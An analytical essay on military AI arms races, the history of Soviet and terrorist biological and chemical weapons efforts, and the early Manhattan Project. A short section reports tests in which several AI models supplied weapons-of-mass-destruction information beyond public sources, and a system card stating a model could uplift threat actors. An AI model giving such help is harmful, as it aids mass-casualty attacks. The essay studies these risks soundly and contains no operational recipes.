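# Are military arms races in AI a serious risk? The arguments and the history of weapons programmes

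## What is meant by a military arms race in AI?

A military arms race in artificial intelligence (AI) is a rivalry in which two or more states build up AI for their armed forces abnormally fast, largely in response to one another. Military AI ranges from software that schedules aircraft repairs or sorts satellite pictures to weapons that choose their own targets. For about a decade, many researchers and officials have warned that such a race could cause a war, a catastrophic accident or the loss of human control over the technology. Others reply that no such race exists, or that states can manage the rivalry and may sometimes be safer because of it. A fair amount of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use "arms race" to mean quite different things.

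### What counts as an arms race

States replace and improve their weapons all the time, so scholars who study arms races look for unusual build-ups. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) took his test from Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Under that definition, military spending in two or more states must grow at abnormal rates at the same time, and the growth must be driven by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. The states' foreign and defence policies must also depend heavily on one another, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable.

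Wallace also gave figures for "abnormal". Defence budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 or 25%. A budget growing at 4.5% a year takes nearly 16 years to double, while one growing at 10% takes about seven and one growing at 25% takes a little over three.

Wallace's definition is stricter than everyday usage. A state that buys a new technology with a rival in mind is only modernising unless its spending also jumps. Two neighbours whose military budgets both rise 12% a year because each government wants jobs in its shipyards are not in an arms race either, since neither is responding to the other.

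Other scholars use different cut-offs or none, though Scharre finds that a rapid rise above normal levels is a common criterion. A spending test suits AI poorly because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or missiles, and private firms do most of the investing, mainly for civilian purposes. Scharre judged in 2021 that military spending on AI was far below the threshold, but this needs checking against newer figures.

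Scharre did allow for a looser sense of the term, borrowed from biology, in which predators and prey both evolve to run faster and neither gains on the other. He thought something similar could happen with speed in warfare if each side automates more of its decisions to keep up with the other. This could happen without a surge in budgets. One can therefore deny that there is an AI arms race in Wallace's sense and still worry about one in the biological sense, as Scharre roughly does.

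### The security dilemma

Two states that both want peace can still end up competing. The standard explanation, which the political scientist Robert Jervis gave in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), is that the steps a state takes to be safer tend to make its rival less safe. The rival responds, and both can end up worse off than when they started.

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, have no plans to attack each other. A gives its air defences software that identifies and shoots at incoming aircraft within seconds, which its government regards as purely defensive. But B's generals can't be sure of A's intentions, and a state with better air defences could attack B and withstand the retaliation. So B automates its air defences too, and adds faster missiles. A's generals now see faster missiles across the border. Both states have spent money on these weapons, and their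 officers have less time to work out whether an aircraft on the radar is an airliner.

Jervis used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model from game theory, to show when states fall into this trap. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for the state concerned.

| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
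| **A automates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by automating whether B holds back (4 against 3) or automates (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both automate and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

The problem changes if automating alone brings only 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because the edge wears off quickly. A state then does best to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and arms only if it expects the other to arm. Mistrust alone keeps that race going, so reassurance might end it. Jervis argued more generally that cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others, when mutual restraint brings large gains and mutual arming large losses, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. He also argued that the dilemma is less severe when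 defence has the advantage over attack.

However, Charles Glaser noted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that making a rival less secure is not obviously bad in itself, since a rival that feels exposed may be more cautious about aggression. The harm comes from how the rival responds, and Glaser has argued that competing is sometimes rational even for a state that expects its rival to arm in reply. Scharre cites poison gas in the First World War as a case where competition went badly. Germany developed gas partly because it feared French work on it, and soldiers on both sides suffered more while neither army gained much.

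### Three competitions under one name

Headlines about "the AI arms race" may refer to any of three competitions, with different entrants and different prizes.

One of the three is the competition among armed forces to field better weapons and command systems. It is the only one about arms in the ordinary sense, and the one Scharre meant when he denied that a race was under way.

Another is the competition to spread AI through the whole economy. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. Scharre expects the larger long-run advantages to come from this spread, and cites the industrial revolution as the precedent. In 1790 Europe had about a quarter of world manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land surface. A weapons programme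 alone could not have produced that change. But a country is not arming just because it adopts a useful technology quickly, and its neighbours may gain from trading with it.

The remaining competition is to be first to build superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the reasoning behind it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Once AI can do AI research, each advance might speed up the next, and the state that gets there first might gain an advantage no rival could overcome. If leaders believe that, coming second looks intolerable. These systems do not exist yet, and private companies are doing most of the competing. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the current race is mostly between companies headquartered in the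 United States.

Some people distinguish carefully between these competitions. Conn (2017) explains in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* that the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines from 2017, include one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and another about companies racing to build AI. Politicians mostly don't make the distinction. When President Trump declares that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", he could mean any of the three. The competitions do reinforce one another, since industrial strength pays for armies and Rendall and colleagues expect a rush to superhuman AI to speed up military AI. Still, evidence that American companies are racing each other is not evidence that the American and Chinese armed forces are doing the same.

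### What the systems look like

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the current excitement about AI. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, which the Pentagon fielded in the 1980s, is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship against incoming missiles. People decide to install it and when to switch it on, but it can then detect a threat and open fire faster than any sailor could. The Army's Patriot missile system, from the same decade, can do much the same against threats from the air.

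These examples come from Horowitz and Kahn (2026), *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Both have worked on these questions for the Pentagon, and they argue that autonomy comes in degrees, so it is better to ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous. They say vague terms were partly responsible for this year's public rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, because the company talked about "fully autonomous weapons" while the Pentagon talked about "autonomous weapon systems", which is a different category.

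A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends military action to a human, who decides. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used one called the Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. Horowitz and Kahn divide an operation into stages. Leaders first decide to start the operation. Staff then work out what to strike, and at this stage the software proposes targets, which people accept or reject. Finally, operators use weapons against the approved targets, and those weapons may be autonomous to varying degrees. On this account the software is not a weapon. That seems right as a definition, but it leaves open how carefully a busy officer checks a long list of suggestions.

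AI could also enter nuclear warning and command, where it might interpret sensor data, advise leaders or, at the extreme, take part in the decision to launch. The nearest precedent is the Soviet "dead hand", a Cold War system meant to ensure retaliation even if a first strike had killed the leadership. It used none of today's machine learning, but Rendall and colleagues treat it as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Several states have recently given assurances that seem to rule out such automation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would stick to that policy, because automation might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground.

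### Where the warning came from

In July 2015, the researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter about autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed it by its launch. The letter, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), defines autonomous weapons to include armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria, but not cruise missiles or drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

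The signatories thought that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable", mainly because autonomous weapons would be cheap. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare or costly raw materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Their main fear was that cheap weapons would spread widely. They barely mentioned war between great powers in the letter, and did not mention superhuman AI.

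Two years later, on 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren, in a lesson to open the school year, that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, credited the remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. Many people took it as a declaration of intent, but Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, pointed out that Putin had also called a monopoly on AI strongly undesirable and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it came to lead. The promise may not have been sincere, but a sentence from a school lesson was weak evidence that Russia was racing.

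Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of the race narrative. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected some real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals. The distinction matters because a defence ministry that wrongly believes it is behind may skip tests and field an unreliable system, and a rival that sees this may rush too. Scharre urged governments to stop talking about an "AI arms race" for a similar reason. Chatham House (2023), a London think tank, also worried that once people assume there is a race, they leave little room to ask whether winning it would be good for anyone.

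### The claims the warning needs

Competition between states over military AI amounts to a race that poses a serious risk only if four claims are true: rivals are racing, racing raises the chance of disaster, the disaster would be grave, and restraint will not come by itself. A critic may deny any one of them, and moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about a 41% chance.

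Critics most often attack the claim that rivals are racing. Dan Weld, a computer scientist, said of the Asilomar principle, "It takes two people to race." Scharre denies that there is a race in weapons. Even Rendall and colleagues, who think a race for superhuman AI would be profoundly dangerous, write that China does not yet appear bent on one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's distinction partly weakens this objection, because some of the dangers require only that one side believes there is a race.

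A critic can also accept that there is a race but deny that it makes disaster more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that arms races do not reliably lead to war, and that much depends on how hostile the states already are and whether attack or defence has the advantage. AI might even reduce the risk by giving leaders better information in a crisis or making arms control agreements easier to monitor.

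How grave the disaster would be depends on the kind of competition. A malfunctioning air-defence battery could kill an airliner full of people. Losing control of superhuman AI could, on the worst accounts, threaten everyone. Another fear, between these two in severity, is that AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and missile launchers, depriving it of its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, responds that states could adopt countermeasures that even superhuman AI would struggle to beat.

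The claim about restraint depends on the numbers in the table. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), taking part in an AI race may serve each participant's short-term interests and still leave humanity worse off. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and states in it would need some outside reason to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) disagree about the race to superhuman AI in particular, arguing in *Against racing to AGI* that it is in nobody's interest because cooperation would serve each state better. If they are right, governments that understood their own position would have good reason to hold back, and the main obstacle would be misjudgement. With ordinary weapons, states have a further reason for restraint, since commanders want equipment that works and obeys. None of these incentives reflects the interests of bystanders. *International Races for Risky Technologies*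 (2022) observes that governments in a technological race often take risks that also fall on the citizens of neutral countries, who have no say.

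## Do lone individuals or state programmes produce the most dangerous weapons?

Popular accounts of weapons of mass destruction often centre on one disturbed person, such as a bitter scientist or a cult leader. If they are right, governments should worry mainly about policing, and rivalry between states is a secondary concern. Biological weapons are the fairest test of this view, because if individuals or small groups could match governments with any weapon that kills on a large scale, it should be with these. Microbes occur in nature and multiply by themselves, whereas a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only states have managed to produce.

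### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The largest attempt to build biological weapons was a state programme, organised and paid for by the Soviet government. It began with a secret decree in 1928. Soviet leaders had good reason to think about disease as a force in war. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, cites an estimate that typhus infected 20 to 30 million people in Soviet territory between 1918 and 1922 and killed about a tenth of them. But Soviet leaders were not responding to a rival. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that no other country had such a programme at the time, and neither Germany nor the United States was then an enemy.

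In 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of the programme, which was to draw on the new techniques of genetic engineering. The United States was destroying its stocks at the time, because President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, in April 1972, and was in breach of it from 1975, when the treaty took effect.

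Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which was officially civilian but reported to a directorate of the general staff. Estimates of the workforce vary widely. *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism*, a chapter of an online course, gives at least 30,000 people for Biopreparat alone. A Federation of American Scientists page gives 25,000 to 32,000 for the wider network and about 10,000 more in Defence Ministry laboratories. Testimony by a former official of the programme, which the Federation also hosts, gives over 60,000.

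By 1990 these people had tested 13 agents along with the means of delivering them, and they maintained standby plants that could start producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. But the results were patchy for the effort involved. Leitenberg reports that nearly twenty years after the expansion, the stockpiles still held only traditional strains, none of them genetically modified. The delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the targets would have had to be in Europe and China.

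The best-documented victims of the Soviet biological weapons programme were Soviet citizens. In 1937 one of its scientists caught plague in an experiment without realising it, travelled to Moscow to report on his work, and infected two other people. All three died. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and Matthew Meselson and colleagues later traced at least 66 deaths to the leak.

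Soviet officials guarded their biological weapons programme more closely than their nuclear programme because the biological one was about to become illegal. The secrecy held even when researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners at length about military strategy between 1990 and 1993. Zilinskas notes that the word "biological" does not appear in the two volumes of those interviews. Western governments learned the full size of the programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

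Exposure did not end the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), a collection of documents from the National Security Archive, shows that the Kremlin debated the cover-up and decided to continue it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 but left the responsible officers in their posts. When Zilinskas wrote in 2016, the military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Russia had gone back to claiming that all the work had been defensive.

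### The false belief about the United States

People inside the Soviet programme usually justified it by saying that the Americans were doing the same. Former Soviet scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the programme, that they had all had to attend KGB briefings where they were told this. This was a false gap, meaning a belief, later disproved, that a rival is ahead or is building a weapon quickly. Nixon had ended the American programme openly, and American and foreign journalists watched the disposal of the stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that were being turned into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

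American officials had helped to create the belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was continuing a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year.

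The two historians have given different answers about whether the deception mattered. Their 2012 book, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, suggested that the false belief may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, as *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* in the Bangor Daily News (2012) reported. They also called the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials and senior scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements could be right, since the false reports might have increased anthrax production without affecting that decision.

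Some senior Soviet officials probably did not believe the American programme still existed. Soviet intelligence never found where it was supposed to be, and Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that it had closed. But Soviet military intelligence regularly exaggerated American strength to the general staff, which helped generals get money for new weapons.

The claim that the Americans were turning genetic engineering into weapons suited two men in particular. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted modern molecular biology in a country where Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas acknowledges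 that the remark may be apocryphal. Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological programme, faced colleagues who thought it useless in a nuclear age.

Zilinskas lists other motives, including planning for a possible war with China, which had clashed with Soviet forces on the border in 1969, and the military's habit of copying whatever the West developed. On this evidence, the Soviet programme was only partly a response to a rival. It was four decades old when Nixon closed the American one, and its sponsors would have wanted the money anyway. But the false belief made their case hard to refute in a government where very few people knew the facts.

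### What groups without a state have managed

Nobody outside government has tried harder to produce weapons of mass destruction than Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It recruited able scientists, and its followers gave it hundreds of millions of dollars (Peter Bergen, CTC Sentinel, 2026). Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had been predicting an apocalypse since 1985. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes, and Asahara then decided to bring about the apocalypse himself. According to Leitenberg's *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (2018), he hoped to start a war between the United States and Japan and to topple the Japanese government.

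Between 1990 and 1993, Aum several times released what it believed were botulinum toxin and anthrax, at sites including the Japanese parliament and two American naval bases. These releases are not known to have hurt anyone. Mice in the cult's own tests stayed healthy, and so did members who accidentally inhaled the material. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had strains that could cause harm.

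Aum had more success with chemical weapons. Its attack on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent, killed 13 people in March 1995 by Bergen's count (others say 12). Estimates of the injured range from over 1,000 to almost 6,000. The Syrian government killed far more people with the same chemical when it attacked Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, killing hundreds in a single night.

Al-Qaeda's biological effort in Afghanistan barely got started. The organisation gave the job to a man with a bachelor's degree whose laboratory experience was testing urine and blood for the Malaysian army. It also paid a Pakistani microbiologist to buy equipment and a dangerous strain of anthrax, but he failed. Leitenberg calls the effort "mildly serious". It still frightened officials in Washington, and Vice President Cheney began travelling with a full biohazard suit.

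The Islamic State came closer to having the advantages of a government. It had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. Its chemists could work in Mosul, which it controlled, without fear of the police. It made mustard gas, apparently through the work of one French national, but the quality was poor. Leitenberg found very few casualties and no deaths in the reports of the gas being used.

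The anthrax letters are the best evidence for the danger from lone attackers. In the weeks after 11 September 2001, somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court weighed the evidence. Bergen and Leitenberg accept the finding, while *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* presents it as the FBI's claim. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

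If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack of this kind depended on a government that had employed Ivins for years and given him access to anthrax. If it was wrong, nobody knows what resources the attacker had, so the case is poor evidence of what an outsider could do. Either way, the attacker killed about a tenth as many people as Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group and shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

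A broader count is consistent with these cases. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, describe a University of Maryland database of more than 517 cases since 1990 in which people outside government sought or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They regard none of these cases as an unequivocal attack with a weapon of mass destruction. Lone actors and small cells with idiosyncratic motives were responsible for 11% of the cases, although some of the religious and nationalist attackers also worked alone.

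| | People | Money | Years | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet biological programme** | Tens of thousands | Unknown, as the archives are closed | 1928 to at least 1992 | Dozens, from accidents |
| **Aum Shinrikyo, biological** | About a dozen leaders, with helpers | Millions of dollars, shared with the chemical work | 1990 to 1995 | None |
| **Aum Shinrikyo, subway sarin attack** | The same inner circle | As above | 1995 | 12 or 13 |
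| **Al-Qaeda, biological** | A handful | Unknown | Until 2001 | None |
| **Anthrax letters** | One, if the FBI was right | The resources of an Army laboratory | 2001 | 5 |

Death tolls understate how dangerous state weapons are, because governments have mostly kept the worst ones in storage. The two atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 killed well over 100,000 people. Bill Patrick, a leading scientist in the American biological programme, said the results of its final trials over the Pacific in 1968 surprised him and his colleagues and persuaded them "beyond a doubt" that they had strategic weapons.

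### Why organisations have done better

Much of the explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. A scientist who has spent years keeping microbes alive knows many things that no manual contains. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, finds that making a militarily useful biological weapon takes more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure. A good part of the necessary skill belonged to the people who had worked there.

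Seiichi Endo, Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist, had studied virology and veterinary medicine and had little experience with bacteria. According to Leitenberg, he told two colleagues that he had mastered in two weeks a procedure that a postdoctoral researcher in a Japanese laboratory had failed to master in six months. The researcher eventually had to go to Paris for training. Endo's colleagues, a metallurgist and a medical doctor, had no responsibility for the biological work and could not check his claim.

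A proper laboratory can divide the work among specialists. This matters because a weapon needs several kinds of expertise, and failure at one stage wastes the work at all the others. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a project has five stages. A team with a specialist for each stage, and a 90% chance of success at each, completes all five about 59% of the time. One person with a 50% chance at each stage completes them about 3% of the time. Bleek similarly argues that if Aum had overcome whatever actually stopped it, several further obstacles would probably have stopped it later.

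States also find it easier to get materials. Aum avoided ordering microbes from legitimate collections because it feared investigators could trace the purchase. Ackerman and Jacome report that experts think enriching uranium or separating plutonium is too complex, costly and detectable for any known terrorist organisation. For comparison, the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

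Secret groups outside government also have to hide from the police. In autumn 1990 Japanese police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the cult's weapons, but Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Government scientists do not have this problem. In the Soviet Union, the security police protected the weapons programme from exposure for decades. Every specialist a secret group outside government recruits makes it more capable but also more likely to attract attention.

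States also struggle to develop biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that biological weapons programmes rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. A review of her book published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, adds that rigid planning and secrecy led some Soviet scientists to fake results. But a government can keep a failing programme going for a very long time. After four decades, some Soviet officers complained that the biological programme was not solving any problems, and the leadership responded by expanding it.

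One weakness in this evidence is that serious attempts outside government have been too rare to rule out a competent one. Bleek knows of only two efforts to make and spread biological weapons as an aerosol, Aum's and the 2001 letters. He thinks Aum failed as much because it bungled the work as because the task was difficult, and he warns that later groups may be less inept.

### The people who built these weapons

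Most of the people behind the worst weapons were sane, and many meant well. General Smirnov headed the Red Army's medical directorate before he took charge of Soviet biological weapons. Zilinskas credits the directorate's work with saving many thousands of lives in the Second World War and returning millions of wounded and sick soldiers to duty. A colleague later called Smirnov "our apologist for biological warfare".

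Many of the scientists under him had ordinary motives. Some wanted laboratories and modern equipment, and some believed the KGB's claim that the Americans were doing the same. Several microbiologists entered the programme in the late 1930s as prisoners, after Stalin's police arrested them for their expertise, and some carried on willingly after their release. Not everyone in the programme was well-meaning, but a test for madness would not have caught them. Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and those who defended the programme in 1992 knew that it was illegal.

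Aum's inner circle got used to violence gradually. They hid the body of a member who had drowned, then killed a man who wanted to leave, and only later tried to kill large numbers of strangers. Employees of a state programme could skip most of these steps. They had a salary, a patriotic reason and a small part in a job whose purpose someone else had approved. This route to mass killing seems to me more worrying than madness, because many more people could take it.

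### The case for fearing one person

The past may be a poor guide if the obstacles are falling. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been mostly good or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks readers to imagine that physics had turned out slightly differently, so that anybody could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Bostrom does not claim that such a technology exists, but he argues that nobody knew in advance that nuclear weapons would be hard to make, and that people cannot count on the same luck with future inventions.

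Such a weapon would be dangerous even if very few people were willing to misuse it. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000 people, and one in 100 million is still 80, each of whom might destroy a city. Ordinary policing would not be enough, because it mostly catches people after they have acted. Bostrom therefore takes seriously the idea that only very intrusive surveillance could keep such a world safe.

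The failures of Aum and al-Qaeda are compatible with his argument and in one respect support it, since both groups wanted to kill on a huge scale and lacked only the means. The best historical reply is that few terrorists want to kill on that scale. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, infected more than 750 people with salmonella to keep them from voting in a local election. Nobody died, and the attack took little skill, yet hardly anyone has copied it. Most terrorists prefer guns, bombs and trucks because these work, but they might switch if something far deadlier became just as easy to use.

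Bostrom considers not just individuals but also technologies that would give powerful states a strong incentive to cause destruction, for example by making a first strike look safe. State programmes can also put weapons within reach of individuals. Leitenberg reports that Leonid Rink, one of the few Soviet chemists who made the Novichok nerve agents, illegally kept some and passed a vial to a criminal gang, which used it to murder a businessman.

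An unstable national leader is a different kind of lone danger. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement, and needs no laboratory skill because thousands of other people have already built them. According to one of his generals, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide on using nuclear weapons. A leader without that fear could do more harm in an afternoon than all the terrorists in the Maryland database combined. This is a strong reason to worry about individuals, but such a leader commands weapons that a state programme built, and an arms race would give him more of them.

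### Does AI shift the balance?

AI could weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge if a model can stand in for the experienced colleague Aum lacked. Bergen scorns past scares about terrorists with such weapons but takes this one seriously. He cites a June 2026 warning by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI that some AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. He also cites research by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which put questions about weapons of mass destruction to 27 models. Fifteen produced information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the researchers considered real assistance.

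These tests measured answers to questions, but Endo had trouble with practical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices to see whether AI improved their performance of such work. Of those who had AI models, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, four people completed the tasks with AI and five without it.

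The result is partly reassuring. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed, and it tested novices, who are not the people most likely to build a weapon. Someone with laboratory experience may benefit more from the same advice.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), which assesses the models' risks, states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nonetheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The company was assessing its own product against a threshold it had set itself.

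Governments have more resources than any other actor. If AI lets a state do with a few hundred scientists what took the Soviet Union tens of thousands, its programme will be cheaper and have fewer people who might defect and expose it. Groups like Aum fall between governments and novices. Aum had plenty of money, years to work and one half-trained biologist, Endo. A trial with novices cannot measure how much a good AI model would have helped him.

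## Was the Manhattan Project a response to a real race?

The Soviet biological weapons programme grew for decades with hardly any rival to justify it. The Manhattan Project has a better claim to be a response to a rival. It was a crash programme, meaning a state programme given exceptional money and priority so that it could reach its goal as fast as possible, and the scientists who pressed for it feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany did have a nuclear programme, but in 1942 the German authorities decided not to attempt a bomb. The Americans began building in earnest that same year, and their project went on for three more years.

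### The first warnings

In 1933 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of a way to release the energy inside atoms. If a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split an atom of some element, and the split atom gave off two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms. The doubling would continue in a chain reaction until the material had released an enormous amount of energy. Szilárd had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs, and he worried about what a Nazi government might do with one. He told few people about his idea and gave his patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

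In December 1938 Otto Hahn, a chemist in Berlin, discovered that neutrons can split uranium, a process physicists called fission. After that the idea of a chain reaction was easy to think of, and at least three other physicists had it within about a week of one another. Szilárd, by then in New York, tried to stop them from publishing. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but gave way when Szilárd and Edward Teller outvoted him. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April 1939 published measurements showing that fission gave off enough neutrons for a chain reaction.

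German scientists saw the implications too. The physicist Cameron Reed recounts in *Piles of piles* (2020) that on 24 April 1939 Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the War Office in Berlin that nuclear physics might lead to very powerful explosives. Another physicist had separately written to the education ministry, and a conference in Berlin on 29 April recommended banning uranium exports. The army took over the work in September, days after the war began. Szilárd and Albert Einstein did not write to President Roosevelt until August, more than three months after Harteck's letter, so the Americans who feared that Germany had started first were right.

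Szilárd kept pressing for secrecy, but how much he achieved is unclear. Fermi agreed not to publish his finding that graphite slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, which makes it a good material for a reactor. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite would not work. His colleagues turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that came mainly from one plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably helped. But Soviet physicists published correct measurements for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

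### From a committee to a crash programme

Roosevelt responded to Einstein's letter by setting up a small Uranium Committee, and American work then moved slowly for three years. *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) argues that so much happened between the letter and the Manhattan Project that Einstein bears little direct responsibility for it.

Britain did more of the early thinking. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from the Nazis, calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. This form of uranium splits most readily but makes up only 0.7% of the natural metal. A French physicist had published an estimate of 44 tons the year before, but Frisch and Peierls thought a pound or two might be enough. They warned the British government that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb and that the best reply to a German one would be a counter-threat.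 Frisch later said he had pursued the idea because it was "reasonably obvious" and some German had very probably had it too.

A British committee, code-named MAUD, reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. It estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants eventually cost over 40 times as much. At the British price Germany could easily have afforded a bomb, so the underestimate made both the Allied project and the German threat look more practical.

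The British sent their findings to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, who ran the Uranium Committee, filed them away without showing them to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He described the results to Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist, and both men lobbied for a bigger effort. Roosevelt approved one on 9 October 1941, before the United States had entered the war. In September 1942 Army General Leslie Groves took charge and the project got top priority.

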